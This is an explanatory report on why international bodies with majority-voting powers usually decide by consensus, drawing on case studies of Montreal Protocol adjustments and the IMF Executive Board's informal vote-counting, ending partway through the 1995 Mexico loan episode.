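# Why international majority-voting powers are almost always exercised by consensus

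## Majority powers, consensus and unanimity

States set up international organisations by treaty to manage common business, such as trade rules, air safety or emergency loans. The charters usually set out how members vote, and many let a majority decide even if the rest object. But in many of these organisations, members seldom vote. They negotiate until nobody objects, and the chair then declares the decision adopted.

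The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets two-thirds of the parties present and voting tighten its controls if they also meet a further test. The result binds every party, including those that voted no. But the treaty text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) allows this vote only "as a last resort", once the parties have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The parties have changed the controls many times, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from Copenhagen in 1992, Vienna in 1995 and Montreal in 1997, among others. The charter of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also provides for a majority vote, with one vote per member, when consensus fails. Yet *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton 2010) quotes the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, who wrote in 2002 that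 "there has been no voting at the WTO".

A majority power is a treaty rule that lets a body adopt a decision over the objection of some members. Unanimity requires every member to agree. Consensus means adoption without a vote because no member formally objects. Unlike unanimity, consensus allows a government that dislikes a proposal to stay silent, or have its doubts recorded in the minutes, without blocking it.

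Unanimity is the oldest of these rules, and it rested on the idea that nobody may impose a decision on a sovereign state. Nineteenth-century technical unions began to vote by majority because their work was narrow and unanimity was impractical. Diplomatic conferences were slower to abandon unanimity. Sohn (1975), in *Voting Procedures in United Nations Conferences for the Codification of International Law*, traces the path from near-unanimity at the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 towards a two-thirds rule under the League of Nations. Consensus spread after 1945, and Payton finds that it rose together with weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes. So consensus developed largely in bodies whose rules already allowed a majority to outvote other members.

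### What counts as consensus

The WTO has the plainest test for consensus, which exists if no member present at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision" (quoted in Payton). A member that abstains, stays silent or misses the meeting cannot block the decision.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) uses "consensus" more loosely. Under Article IX of the *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2009), its Assembly of all members decides most matters of substance by consensus, but if the members cannot reach one, consensus "shall be considered achieved if no more than 2 Members object". A meeting of a hundred governments can therefore adopt a decision over two objections, which by the definitions above makes this a majority power with a very high threshold, even though the statute calls it consensus. The budget, the work programme and amendments to the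 statute need full consensus, without the allowance for two objectors. If consensus fails on the choice of headquarters or Director-General, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the chair looks for a "sense of the meeting", which in practice is a position whose supporters hold enough weighted votes to adopt it.

The UN Charter has no rule on consensus in the General Assembly. Members developed the practice by habit, and Payton estimates that they adopt roughly three-quarters of their resolutions without a vote. Even an abstention may be enough to bring on a vote. In 1992 a resolution on a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency passed by 146 votes to none, with Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstaining. Under the WTO's test, the five abstainers would not have broken the consensus.

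Diplomats have long disagreed about whether consensus means unanimity. When governments discussed procedure for the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea in 1973, an Ethiopian delegate warned against requiring consensus on every issue, especially if it meant unanimity. A German delegate said that it need not. Sohn records both statements, along with a proposal that any vote on substance should require nine-tenths of those voting. The conference settled on a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on substance until all efforts at consensus had failed. Payton explains that, on each contested matter, delegates therefore had to decide first whether those efforts had failed, which took a two-thirds majority, and then whether to adopt the text.

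Part of the confusion arises because "consensus" can mean either a way of negotiating or a way of adopting a decision. In the first sense, negotiators keep reworking a text until all of them can accept it. In the second, a text is adopted without a vote if nobody objects at the end. A chair can secure adoption by consensus with little reworking, by presenting a finished text to a minority too small or too tired to resist.

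### What happens to an outvoted state

If the members do vote and a government loses, the consequences depend first on the treaty and then on what the government chooses to do.

Some decisions bind even the parties that voted against them. Once the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt an adjustment, which changes the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, the depositary notifies every party, and the change takes effect six months later unless the decision sets another date. A United Nations handbook records that the Second and Fourth Meetings of the Parties used this procedure to cut production and consumption. IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), an account of that year's ozone negotiations, notes that adjustments enter into force automatically while amendments to the treaty need ratification. A party that opposes an amendment can therefore decline to ratify it.

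Other treaties give outvoted members a legal right to opt out of a decision by filing an objection, a reservation or a notice that their national practice differs. Some work by tacit acceptance, under which an adopted change binds the members unless enough of them object by a deadline, so a reluctant government has to act in time. WTO members have stronger protection because amendments to their obligations do not bind them, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review that describes itself as rough. A majority there could change the text without adding to the duties of a member that refused the amendment.

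A state that is legally bound by a majority decision may also refuse to carry it out or leave the body. If a factory keeps making a banned refrigerant, the government of the country where it stands has to close it, because no international police force will. That government may have voted against the ban. A body can therefore have full legal power to decide by majority and still depend on the cooperation of the outvoted states for its decisions to take effect.

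### Types of voting rule and how common they are

Voting rules differ in more than the size of the majority. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, a law-and-economics study, distinguish five dimensions, which Forethought sets out along with many examples:

- Votes may be equal or weighted. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the European Union holds about 45 per cent of the votes and each of the six other members about 9 per cent.
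- The threshold may lie anywhere between a bare majority and the agreement of all.
- The members may sit in separate chambers that must each approve. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, in effect needs two-thirds of its members and at least a tie in each of four chambers.
- The body may have authority to bind its members or only to recommend. Powerful states accepted equal votes in the General Assembly partly because its resolutions would not bind them.
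- One body may use different rules for different questions, as IRENA's Assembly does.

A double majority, which can combine several of these features, requires a majority within each of two groups of members or by two measures. The Montreal Protocol has used both kinds. Its original rule required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London Amendment replaced the consumption requirement with a majority among the developing countries that have a slower timetable under Article 5 and a majority among the other parties.

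Posner and Sykes treat the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off. Bargaining takes more time and resources when more states have to agree, but a higher threshold also makes it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. They expect groups of similar states to accept lower thresholds, because a member has less to fear from being outvoted by states much like itself.

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) has the best count of the voting rules that founders chose. It covers 266 of the 334 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1944 and 2005, leaving out those without usable information on their original rule. In Forethought's rounded figures, about 45 per cent had majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent had weighted voting. About two thirds therefore started with a rule under which a member could be outvoted.

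Size and subject explain much of the variation in voting rules. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, a body with five founding members has about an even chance of choosing unanimity. The chance falls to about one in four with fifteen founders and is close to zero above forty. A focus on international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. A bank or fund is 76 percentage points more likely to adopt weighted voting, which fits the idea that large contributors demand influence to match their contributions before they join.

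The dataset has no separate category for consensus. Blake and Payton code a body as unanimous if votes are equal and any single member can block a decision. NATO, whose rule they describe as consensus, meets that test. Their 35 per cent therefore includes both charters that require every member to vote in favour and charters that require only that no member object. They also record only one rule per organisation, the one its highest body uses for ordinary business, so the data omit special majorities and the rules of executive boards. Economic organisations and those with a major power among the founders are probably overrepresented, since their charters are easier to find.

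Blake and Payton coded organisations' charters rather than their practice, which is the larger difficulty in using their data to study how states use majority powers. An organisation that votes every month receives the same code as one that has not voted in decades if their founding rules match.

### What a record without votes can hide

Counting votes only partly fills that gap. When a body adopts a decision by consensus, the minutes may show only that nobody objected, whether the doubters changed their minds, received something in return or saw that they would lose. Payton argues that states bargain in the shadow of the vote, meaning that they all know how a vote would end and adjust accordingly. A voting rule can therefore shape a decision even when no vote is held.

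A declared consensus can include members who still disagree. In 1959 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, was discussing what majority a conference should need to adopt its own rules of procedure. Most members favoured a simple majority, and the chairman declared a consensus. Sohn recounts that the Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin said he disagreed but did not ask for a vote. Tunkin may have seen that he would lose, or he may have thought the point too minor to contest, and the term "consensus" applies in either case.

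Compensation can be just as hard to see in a tally of votes, because the bargain may be settled without one. Before the Uruguay Round, five developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting the trade talks. The United States, the European Community and Japan did not push for a vote, which Payton thinks they would probably have lost. Instead, they reopened the terms and added issues the five insisted on. Diplomats call this a package deal, a bargain that joins several issues so that each member gains enough to accept the whole.

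The possibility of a vote can also stop proposals before anyone decides on them. Blake and Payton report that at the Inter-American Development Bank, which takes most decisions by consensus, sponsors have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the support to win a formal vote. A researcher who studies only adopted decisions will miss these cases.

The side with more votes does not always get its way either. At the Law of the Sea conference, the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, had enough votes to dominate. According to Payton, it accepted consensus anyway because the industrial states could stay out of any treaty adopted against their wishes, and a seabed regime without them would have been worth much less. During the negotiations, there were no votes on substance because the majority held back.

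Comparing the final text with the opening positions helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the text moved a long way towards the minority, the majority probably made concessions to get agreement. If it barely moved, the minority may have expected to be outvoted, or it may have been persuaded, and only drafts, private papers or interviews could show which. The political economist Ngaire Woods, whom Payton cites, argued in 2000 that consensus in the IMF and the World Bank closely reflects the formal distribution of votes. If she is right, voting on every decision there would produce much the same results.

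The votes that are held are also a poor sample of disagreement. When the result is obvious, states often skip the vote, but sometimes they force one so they can record their dissent without risk of changing the outcome.

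## The Montreal Protocol: binding adjustments to ozone controls

When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Scientists were still working out how much damage these chemicals did, and the negotiators expected to need tighter limits later. Waiting for every country to ratify each new limit could have taken years, so they let the parties tighten the limits by a simple decision, called an adjustment. According to UNEP's *2012: A Success in the Making* (2012), an anniversary history of the treaty, few negotiators probably foresaw how often the parties would use it.

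### The procedure in Article 2(9)

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires any adjustment to be based on the parties' assessments of scientific, environmental, technical and economic findings on ozone. The parties carry out these assessments at least every four years, and since 1989 they have relied on panels of volunteer experts. An adjustment can revise the figure for how much a listed chemical harms the ozone layer, or change how much of that chemical each country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports.

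The Secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties may vote only after every effort at consensus has failed. To pass, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others. Article 5 parties are developing countries whose consumption of the controlled substances per person was low when they joined or soon after.

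If 100 developing countries (Article 5 parties) and 50 developed countries vote, a proposal needs 100 votes in favour, including at least 51 from developing countries and at least 26 from developed countries. Twenty-five developed countries could therefore defeat a proposal supported by the other 125 parties, including every developing country.

An adopted adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, sends notice of it. An outvoted party has no right to opt out. AHRI's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2023), a guide from the American air-conditioning and heating industry, notes that Article 18 forbids reservations. A government that could not accept an adjustment would have to break the rules or withdraw from the treaty.

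### Why the parties dropped the consumption test

The original rule required the majority to represent half of all consumption, so a few heavy users could block an adjustment that nearly every other party wanted. Countries that used very little had almost no weight in this part of the test. UNEP says the rule was changed because it gave the largest users undue power.

UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced the earlier voting requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. This gave developing countries a collective veto over limits that would apply to them. Developed countries kept a veto too, so the more numerous developing countries could not impose a schedule on the states that would pay for much of it. A single large consumer country could no longer block a decision alone or with a few partners.

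The new voting rule was an amendment, so it needed ratification before it could apply. The consumption test was still in force when the parties adopted the London adjustments in June 1990.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can add a new chemical only by amending the treaty, not by adjustment, and each state can then decide whether to ratify the amendment.

The difference shows in the September 2007 ratification counts in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007). Of the Protocol's 191 parties, 186 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, 178 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, 157 the Montreal Amendment of 1997 and 132 the Beijing Amendment of 1999. Eight years after the Beijing Amendment, 59 parties had still not accepted its new controls.

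Ratification also limits what "binding on all parties" can mean for an adjustment. The Copenhagen Amendment introduced the first controls on HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which industry used as a temporary replacement for CFCs. Thirteen parties had not ratified it by 2007. A tighter HCFC schedule could hardly bind a state that had never accepted an HCFC schedule, although the treaty's trade rules treat such a state as a non-party for HCFCs.

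The most recent amendment took much longer than any adjustment. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controls on HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which are powerful greenhouse gases, in 2009. The parties adopted them at Kigali in October 2016, after what Birmpili, who headed the Ozone Secretariat, counts as six years of discussion and one of formal negotiation (*Montreal Protocol at 30*, 2018). Unlike an adjustment, the amendment then had to go through national ratification procedures. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president sent the amendment to the Senate only in November 2021, more than five years after its adoption.

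### Whether the parties have ever voted

The best evidence is a 2012 statement by UNEP, which administers the treaty, that the Protocol's voting procedures "have never had to be used" and that the parties had taken every decision by consensus. By then the parties had adopted adjustments at six meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp 2014), a study of whether the UN climate convention should adopt majority voting, reports the same record.

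UNEP's list of adjustments has one later entry, from the Quito meeting of 2018, but there is less evidence of how the parties adopted it. *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)*, a page written by the environmental group SilverLining after the Kigali meeting, says the parties work by "unanimous consensus" but does not discuss the Quito decision. Very likely no adjustment has ever gone to a vote, though direct confirmation extends only to 2012.

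Consensus has sometimes been slow. In November 2003 the parties could not agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil. Instead of voting, they called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting, where they settled the exemptions for 2005 in March 2004. A year later they left part of the next round unfinished and had to call another extraordinary meeting. In December 2005 they also put off a European proposal to adjust the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries, a delay that a count of adopted adjustments would not show. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists these episodes in its history of the talks.

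Kemp thinks the possibility of a vote helps produce consensus, because a government that could be outvoted has a reason to settle rather than hold out. He contrasts this with the climate convention, where Saudi Arabia blocked the proposed rules of procedure shortly before the first conference of the parties, and the parties have worked without an agreed voting rule since. UNEP attributes the consensus on ozone to the parties' cooperative spirit. Either explanation fits the record of adoption without votes, so evidence of what moved the reluctant states has to come from the bargains themselves.

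### London, 1990: tighter limits and a fund

By 1990 the original limits were plainly too weak. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the London meeting that freezing CFC production and then halving it would not save the ozone layer. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that many developed countries wanted to end CFC use by 1997. Several developing countries said they could not meet even the existing deadlines without more money and technology, and one complained that it had turned investors away because of its CFC quota.

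The states that mattered most to the bargain were not parties, so no majority of the parties could bind them. Delegations from 54 parties attended, along with 42 states that had not joined, including China and India. Tolba noted that the existing parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption of these chemicals. But China and India held more than a third of the world's people, and if they industrialised with CFCs, cuts elsewhere would achieve much less.

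The parties could put pressure on countries outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. Starting in January 1990, the treaty banned imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties, and the London text added a ban on exports to them from 1993. UNEP credits these trade rules with helping to bring every country into the treaty. But a country with its own chemical industry could make CFCs at home, so the trade rules alone might not have been enough to persuade it to join.

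The deal had four main parts:

- For CFCs, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Consumption and production had to fall to half of the 1986 level by 1995 and to 15 per cent by 1997.
- For halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, they replaced a freeze with a phase-out by 2000, except for essential uses.
- Developing countries could delay compliance by ten years.
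- A new Multilateral Fund would pay their agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of meeting the limits, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant.

The London Amendment also required contributions to be additional to existing aid, so that donors could not relabel money they already gave. It acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this finance and on the transfer of technology. If either fell short, a developing country could notify the Secretariat that it was unable to meet its obligations. The other parties could not then begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do.

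Donors had doubts as well. One large potential contributor, which UNEP's report does not name, insisted that the Fund create no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. Britain offered at least $9 million for the first three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Developing countries and the other parties shared control of the Fund, with seven members each on its first executive committee.

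The parties adopted the adjustments, the amendment and the decisions on the Fund by consensus on 29 June 1990. India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government, and China's delegate promised to do the same. Neither country had a vote, but the parties had shaped much of the package to get them to join.

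Governments that wanted faster cuts also compromised. The European Commission said it had "reluctantly accepted" a CFC schedule it thought too weak, and a group of delegations declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997 whatever the treaty required. An environmental observer at the meeting estimated that Tolba's proposals would allow about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC production before the phase-out, compared with about 2 million under the European plan. It is unclear whether the governments that wanted faster cuts could have won a vote, because they would have needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for half of all consumption.

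The parties agreed in London to hold a review in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the cuts. At Copenhagen that year they tightened the schedules again and set developed countries a 1996 deadline for CFCs, a year earlier than the group had asked for in London. A government loses less by accepting a weak schedule if it can reopen the matter two years later.

The parties reached the bargain about fifteen months after a conference on the ozone layer in London in early 1989. At their first meeting, in Helsinki, they reached political agreement to strengthen the treaty, and a working group then drafted the texts. Under the six-month rule, the proposed adjustments had to reach governments by 27 December 1989. The working group was still negotiating just before the ministers arrived in June 1990.

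The Fund outlasted the temporary arrangement that set it up, which ran from 1991 to 1993. By 2012 it had paid for more than 6,000 projects, and Birmpili puts its total contribution at over $3.8 billion by 2018.

### 2007: an earlier end to HCFCs

The second bargain is a better test of the majority power, because the reluctant states were now inside the treaty. HCFCs had been useful substitutes for CFCs, but they also damage the ozone layer and warm the climate. In 1995 the parties had given developing countries until 2016 to freeze their HCFC consumption and until 2040 to end it. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* had set the freeze at each country's 2015 consumption, so a country could get a higher limit by increasing its consumption until then.

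At the Montreal meeting of September 2007, the United States wanted the parties to agree that week on an earlier phase-out. It argued that this would do more for the climate than current measures under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited greenhouse gases. Argentina and Brazil had submitted a joint proposal for faster cuts, though Brazil stressed that the cuts would depend on sufficient funding.

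China was the most openly hesitant of the large developing countries. Its delegation listed obstacles, including a lack of alternative technologies and harm to the economy, and said success would depend on the support of key industries. India asked for technology on fair and favourable terms. Russia wanted an assessment of the economic and technical effects first. Japan, a donor rather than a potential recipient of funding, also had doubts and said any decision had to take available resources into account.

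The parties brought the freeze for developing countries forward from 2016 to 2013 and the phase-out from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment after that. All 191 parties accepted the decision by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article. By the article's estimate, the faster phase-out could avoid emissions equivalent to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040.

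In return, the reluctant states received a commitment to work out the cost and take it into account in the next round of funding. No one had yet fixed a sum, and the chair of the Fund's executive committee told the same meeting that the committee still lacked guidelines for costing an HCFC phase-out. Governments therefore commissioned a short expert study, due early in 2008, on how much money the Fund would need. *Governments Agree to Accelerated*, the Brazilian group Pick-upau's copy of UNEP's press release, describes the arrangement.

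China and India thus accepted earlier dates before they knew what they would be paid. This was probably easier because donors had replenished the Fund every three years, pledging more than $2 billion since 1991, and because the treaty already obliged the Fund to meet agreed incremental costs.

A proposal with early dates and no money might well have failed to win a majority of the Article 5 parties. China and India had only two votes between them, and the opening statements show wide support for faster cuts, but much of that support was conditional. Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Togo and others tied the phase-out to finance or assistance. If the proposal included money, it hardly needed a vote. The double majority probably strengthened the case for compensation even though no one invoked it.

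The notice rule required the proposals to circulate by about 17 March 2007, six months before the meeting opened on 17 September. The parties adopted the deal on the evening of 21 September, the fifth day of the meeting, so at least six months passed between proposal and adoption.

### Which delays a vote could have removed

Most of the delay in these two cases came from fixed steps in the procedure. Governments must have a proposal for six months before a majority can decide on it, so voting does not shorten the notice period. In practice, adjustments have then taken more than six months after adoption to enter into force, because the six-month period starts only when the depositary sends the notice.

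| Change | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | about 8 months |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | about 10 months |
| Montreal adjustments | September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | about 8½ months |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | about 26½ months |

The entry-into-force dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997), and the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The London dates imply that the depositary sent its notice about ten weeks after the meeting.

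More than fourteen months passed between the last day for circulating the London proposals and the day the adjustments took effect. The meeting took only three of those days, so voting on the first morning would have saved two days at most. The parties could have saved more time by setting an earlier date of entry into force in the decision, as Article 2(9) allows, but they could have done that by consensus as easily as by vote.

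A vote would save time when a proposal fails to win consensus, because the parties normally meet once a year and each failure can delay the proposal by twelve months. The European proposal on methyl bromide in 2005 is the most likely example, but it concerned the schedule for developing countries and would have needed a majority of those countries to pass.

An adjustment does not stop production at once, even after it enters into force. The London schedule gave developed countries until 2000 to end CFC use and developing countries ten more years, because factories had to install new equipment and some substitutes were not ready. A majority could have chosen earlier dates, but companies would still have needed time to convert.

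## The IMF Executive Board: votes counted but not taken

The IMF's Executive Board approves loans to countries that are running short of foreign currency, sometimes when they are days away from default. The Board's 25 directors usually meet several times a week, according to the IMF, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol normally meet once a year. A simple majority can approve a loan over the objections of the rest. The directors rarely hold a formal vote, though they generally know what the result would be.

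### How the votes are weighted

A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which reflects the size of its economy and determines how much it pays into the Fund. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists the United States with 16.53 per cent of the votes, Japan with 6.16 and China with 6.09. A later IMF table puts their shares at 16.50, 6.14 and 6.08 per cent, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists the United States as the largest vote holder.

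These three countries each have their own director, but most members share one. A director must cast the whole group's votes the same way. In 2017 the director who cast Belgium's 65,571 votes also cast Armenia's 2,752, so the two countries could not take opposite sides in a Board vote. *Improving IMF Governance and Increasing the Influence of Developing Countries* (2005), which Murilo Portugal wrote while he was an executive director, puts the combined voting share of poorer members in groups that mix richer and poorer countries at 6.9 per cent. If the directors of these groups usually side with the industrial countries, the poorer members' votes are usually cast that way too.

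Most decisions, including every decision to lend, need more than half of the votes cast (Mountford 2008, *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund*). Decisions outside the Fund's ordinary business need either 70 or 85 per cent of all the votes in the institution. For example, increasing the number of elected directors takes an 85 per cent vote of the governors, who rank above the Board and are mostly finance ministers and central bank heads.

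The effect of abstaining depends on the majority required. A loan needs a majority of the votes cast, so if directors with 40 per cent of all votes abstain, supporters need just over 30 per cent to win. If the same directors abstain on a decision that needs 70 or 85 per cent of all votes, they defeat it. A director can therefore abstain on a loan to show disapproval while making it easier for the supporters to win.

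### Rule C-10 and the sense of the meeting

Under the IMF's Rule C-10, which the Board adopted in 1946, the chair "shall ordinarily ascertain the sense of the meeting" instead of taking a formal vote. Any director can still require a vote. The chair is the Managing Director, who also heads the staff and votes only to break a tie. The *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund* give the chair of the governors a similar option, but the governors regularly vote by mail on matters such as directors' pay.

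The Board first called the result of this process "consensus", which it defined in January 1947 as a position held by a majority but not by all directors. Four months later it switched to "sense of the meeting", which requires only enough votes to win (Chelsky, *Summarizing the Views of the IMF Executive Board*). The chair can therefore find a sense of the meeting even when several directors object, whereas a single formal objection prevents consensus at the WTO.

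In practice, chairs seek more support than the required majority. Under 2007 guidance, that majority should be "very comfortably satisfied", and all or almost all directors should be willing not to vote against the result. Portugal also describes chairs trying to avoid both a narrow majority and strong dissent. When directors disagree sharply over a policy, the chair may ask the staff for another paper and hold more meetings until more directors can accept it.

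Most discussions end with the chair reading aloud a "summing up". The staff draft it before the meeting, assuming that directors will agree with them, and directors never see that draft. The Secretary, who keeps the Board's records, then amends it to reflect what directors write and say. A director who disagrees with the account can object after the chair reads it. For loans, the Board normally adopts a separate text as its formal decision, and the summing up explains the context.

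When a matter needs a special majority, the Secretary also keeps an informal count of the votes. Mountford, who had worked in the Secretary's department, reports that the Board settles most of these matters without a formal vote, though the chair and directors know what the result would be.

In the summing up, the chair describes disagreement using a set of standard words, without naming the directors who disagreed. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) defines how many directors each word represents.

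| Directors who share the view | Wording |
|---|---|
| At least 15 | "Most" |
| 10 to 15 | "Many" |
| 6 to 9 | "A number of" |
| 5 or 6 | "Some" |
| 2 to 4 | "A few" |

"Directors", with no qualifier, means that the required majority is secure and that all or almost all directors can go along with the decision. In a list from 1983, "the view is held that" meant the view of the United States. The Secretary warned at the time that "many" directors might be enough for a simple majority but not for a decision requiring an 85 per cent majority.

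The Secretary's department also presumes that a director who does not speak agrees with the staff. In a formal vote that needs a simple majority, the same silence counts as an abstention. An apparently broad agreement may therefore include directors who never said they were in favour.

Chelsky compared the summings up of six reviews of national economies, held between 2005 and 2007, with the directors' statements. Directors disagreed significantly about Italy's competitiveness, but the summing up did not mention the disagreement. The one for the United States referred to minority views 16 times. Six cases are too few to show how often summings up omit dissent. But in a survey by the Fund's evaluation office, almost half of the current and former Board members who replied thought summings up paid too little attention to minority views, compared with 26 per cent of senior staff.

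### When most directors are on the losing side

The standard words refer to the number of directors, but decisions depend on votes, so a proposal can pass even when most directors oppose it. Suppose the United States, Japan and China support a proposal that needs a simple majority. Together they have 28.72 per cent of the votes. The other 22 directors share 71.28 per cent, an average of 3.24 per cent each, so the seven largest of them must hold at least 22.68 per cent. If those seven also support the proposal, the ten directors in favour have at least 51.4 per cent and can carry it, even if the other fifteen, who count as "most" directors, vote against.

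If a proposal needs 85 per cent of the votes and every director except the American supports it, the proposal fails, because the other 24 directors have only 83.5 per cent.

A simple count of directors would mislead in both cases. The IMF's guidance lets the chair refer to "a majority of the Board" or "a significant minority of the Board" when voting strength matters more than the number of directors.

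These figures can affect the bargaining even if nobody calls a vote. In the first case, the fifteen opponents can ask for changes, and they have some chance of getting them because the chair wants broad support. But if they refuse every offer, the other ten can go ahead without them. In the second case, the 24 supporters would gain nothing by calling a vote, so they have to persuade the United States or drop the proposal. The minutes might record no vote in either case. Consensus can therefore reflect the formal distribution of votes as closely as Ngaire Woods argued it does.

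The United States, Japan and China do not regularly vote as a bloc. The Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) is a more familiar one. Portugal (2005) wrote that the G-7 fell somewhat short of a majority but that the Fund was highly unlikely to approve anything the group firmly opposed. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Governance* reports that a fifth of the members could form a majority under the voting shares of the time.

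Portugal proposed a rule for cases like the first example, where a narrow majority of votes favors one side of a policy question and a majority of directors favors the other. The chair would have to postpone the decision once and look for a compromise. Portugal said this would formalize what chairs used to do anyway.

### What happens before the meeting

Directors increasingly state their positions in writing before they meet. Mountford reports that they circulated 956 written statements in 1999 and 3,948 in 2005, while the number of items open to such statements fell from 284 to 274. The average rose from 3.4 statements per item to 14.4. Over the same period, the time the Board spent on these items fell from 558 hours to 316. The average country discussion shrank from 1.7 hours to one hour, and the average policy discussion from 2.6 hours to 1.6.

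The statements give the chair an early idea of how much support a proposal has. They are weaker evidence that directors negotiate with one another in advance. Chelsky says directors wrote more of them mainly to save meeting time. Often more than half arrived after the deadline of noon on the day before the meeting, so other directors were less likely to have read them.

Loans show more clearly how much is settled before the Board meets. The staff negotiate the terms with the borrowing government, and the Managing Director decides when to bring the loan to the Board. Portugal says that staff and management consider the risk of rejection, so that only loans almost certain to pass reach the Board. In large or contentious cases, management sounds out the G-7 before the other directors.

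Directors can approve some uncontroversial proposals without meeting. Under a procedure called lapse of time, a proposal is approved unless someone requests a meeting by a deadline. The IMF's *Committee on the Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2022) used it for a draft report dated 15 June, with a deadline of noon on 21 June. According to another IMF committee record, the whole Board could approve election rules the same way if there was broad agreement. Requesting a meeting opens the proposal to discussion but does not defeat it. The procedure saves time when nobody objects, but large emergency loans are seldom that uncontroversial.

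### Mexico, 1995

Mexico devalued the peso on 20 December 1994 and let it float two days later, as investors pulled their money out. The government did not want to borrow from the IMF. Mexico had just joined the OECD, a group of rich industrial nations, and the government hoped the United States would lend enough on its own. By the time it asked the IMF for help, on 6 January 1995, the peso had lost 40 per cent of its value against the dollar. *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history based partly on internal documents and interviews, follows the negotiations almost day by day.

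An IMF team arrived in Mexico City on 10 January hoping to agree terms within a week, but the talks took more than two. Guillermo Ortiz, the finance minister, wanted smaller budget cuts than the staff proposed and more room to adjust if conditions changed. Meanwhile, Michel Camdessus, the Managing Director, had promised President Zedillo that he would seek a much larger loan than the $2.5 billion under discussion, and he had to win the directors' support.

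He put his case to them informally on 12 January, arguing that the crisis could spread to other countries. Most of the European directors doubted this. Stefan Schoenberg, the German director, led a second objection, that the Fund should not lend to one country to protect another and that, if Argentina was at risk, the Fund should lend to Argentina.

Several directors were still opposed on 26 January, when Camdessus told his staff to finalise a loan of $7.8 billion, three times Mexico's quota. Ortiz signed the letter setting out Mexico's commitments, and the Board was due to consider the request on 1 February. Before then, the staff had to send their report by telex or fax to governments around the world. Frustrated by the delay, Camdessus complained that the Fund was handling a twenty-first-century crisis with nineteenth-century techniques.

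The largest part of the rescue, a planned US guarantee of $40 billion of loans to Mexico, collapsed on the evening of 30 January, when the Clinton administration learned that Congress would not approve it. Around midnight President Clinton agreed to lend $20 billion from a Treasury fund instead. Camdessus heard the news shortly before six the next morning. Within about an hour he had decided to ask the Board for $17.8 billion, by far the largest commitment in the Fund's history. The Fund would reduce the extra $10 billion by whatever he could raise from countries outside the Group of Ten, whose industrial members were already contributing through their central banks.

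Camdessus told Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, about the plan by telephone at seven o'clock. Rubin asked whether he could deliver such a large loan. Camdessus replied that the Board would have to approve it if it wanted him to stay in his job. He called a Board meeting for nine o'clock. The rules normally require two business days' notice but allow exceptions in special circumstances. Some directors, led by Schoenberg and Huw Evans, the British director, reacted bitterly. They thought he had in effect committed the Fund after talking to the Americans but not to the rest of the Board. Camdessus asked whether anyone thought he had a real choice.

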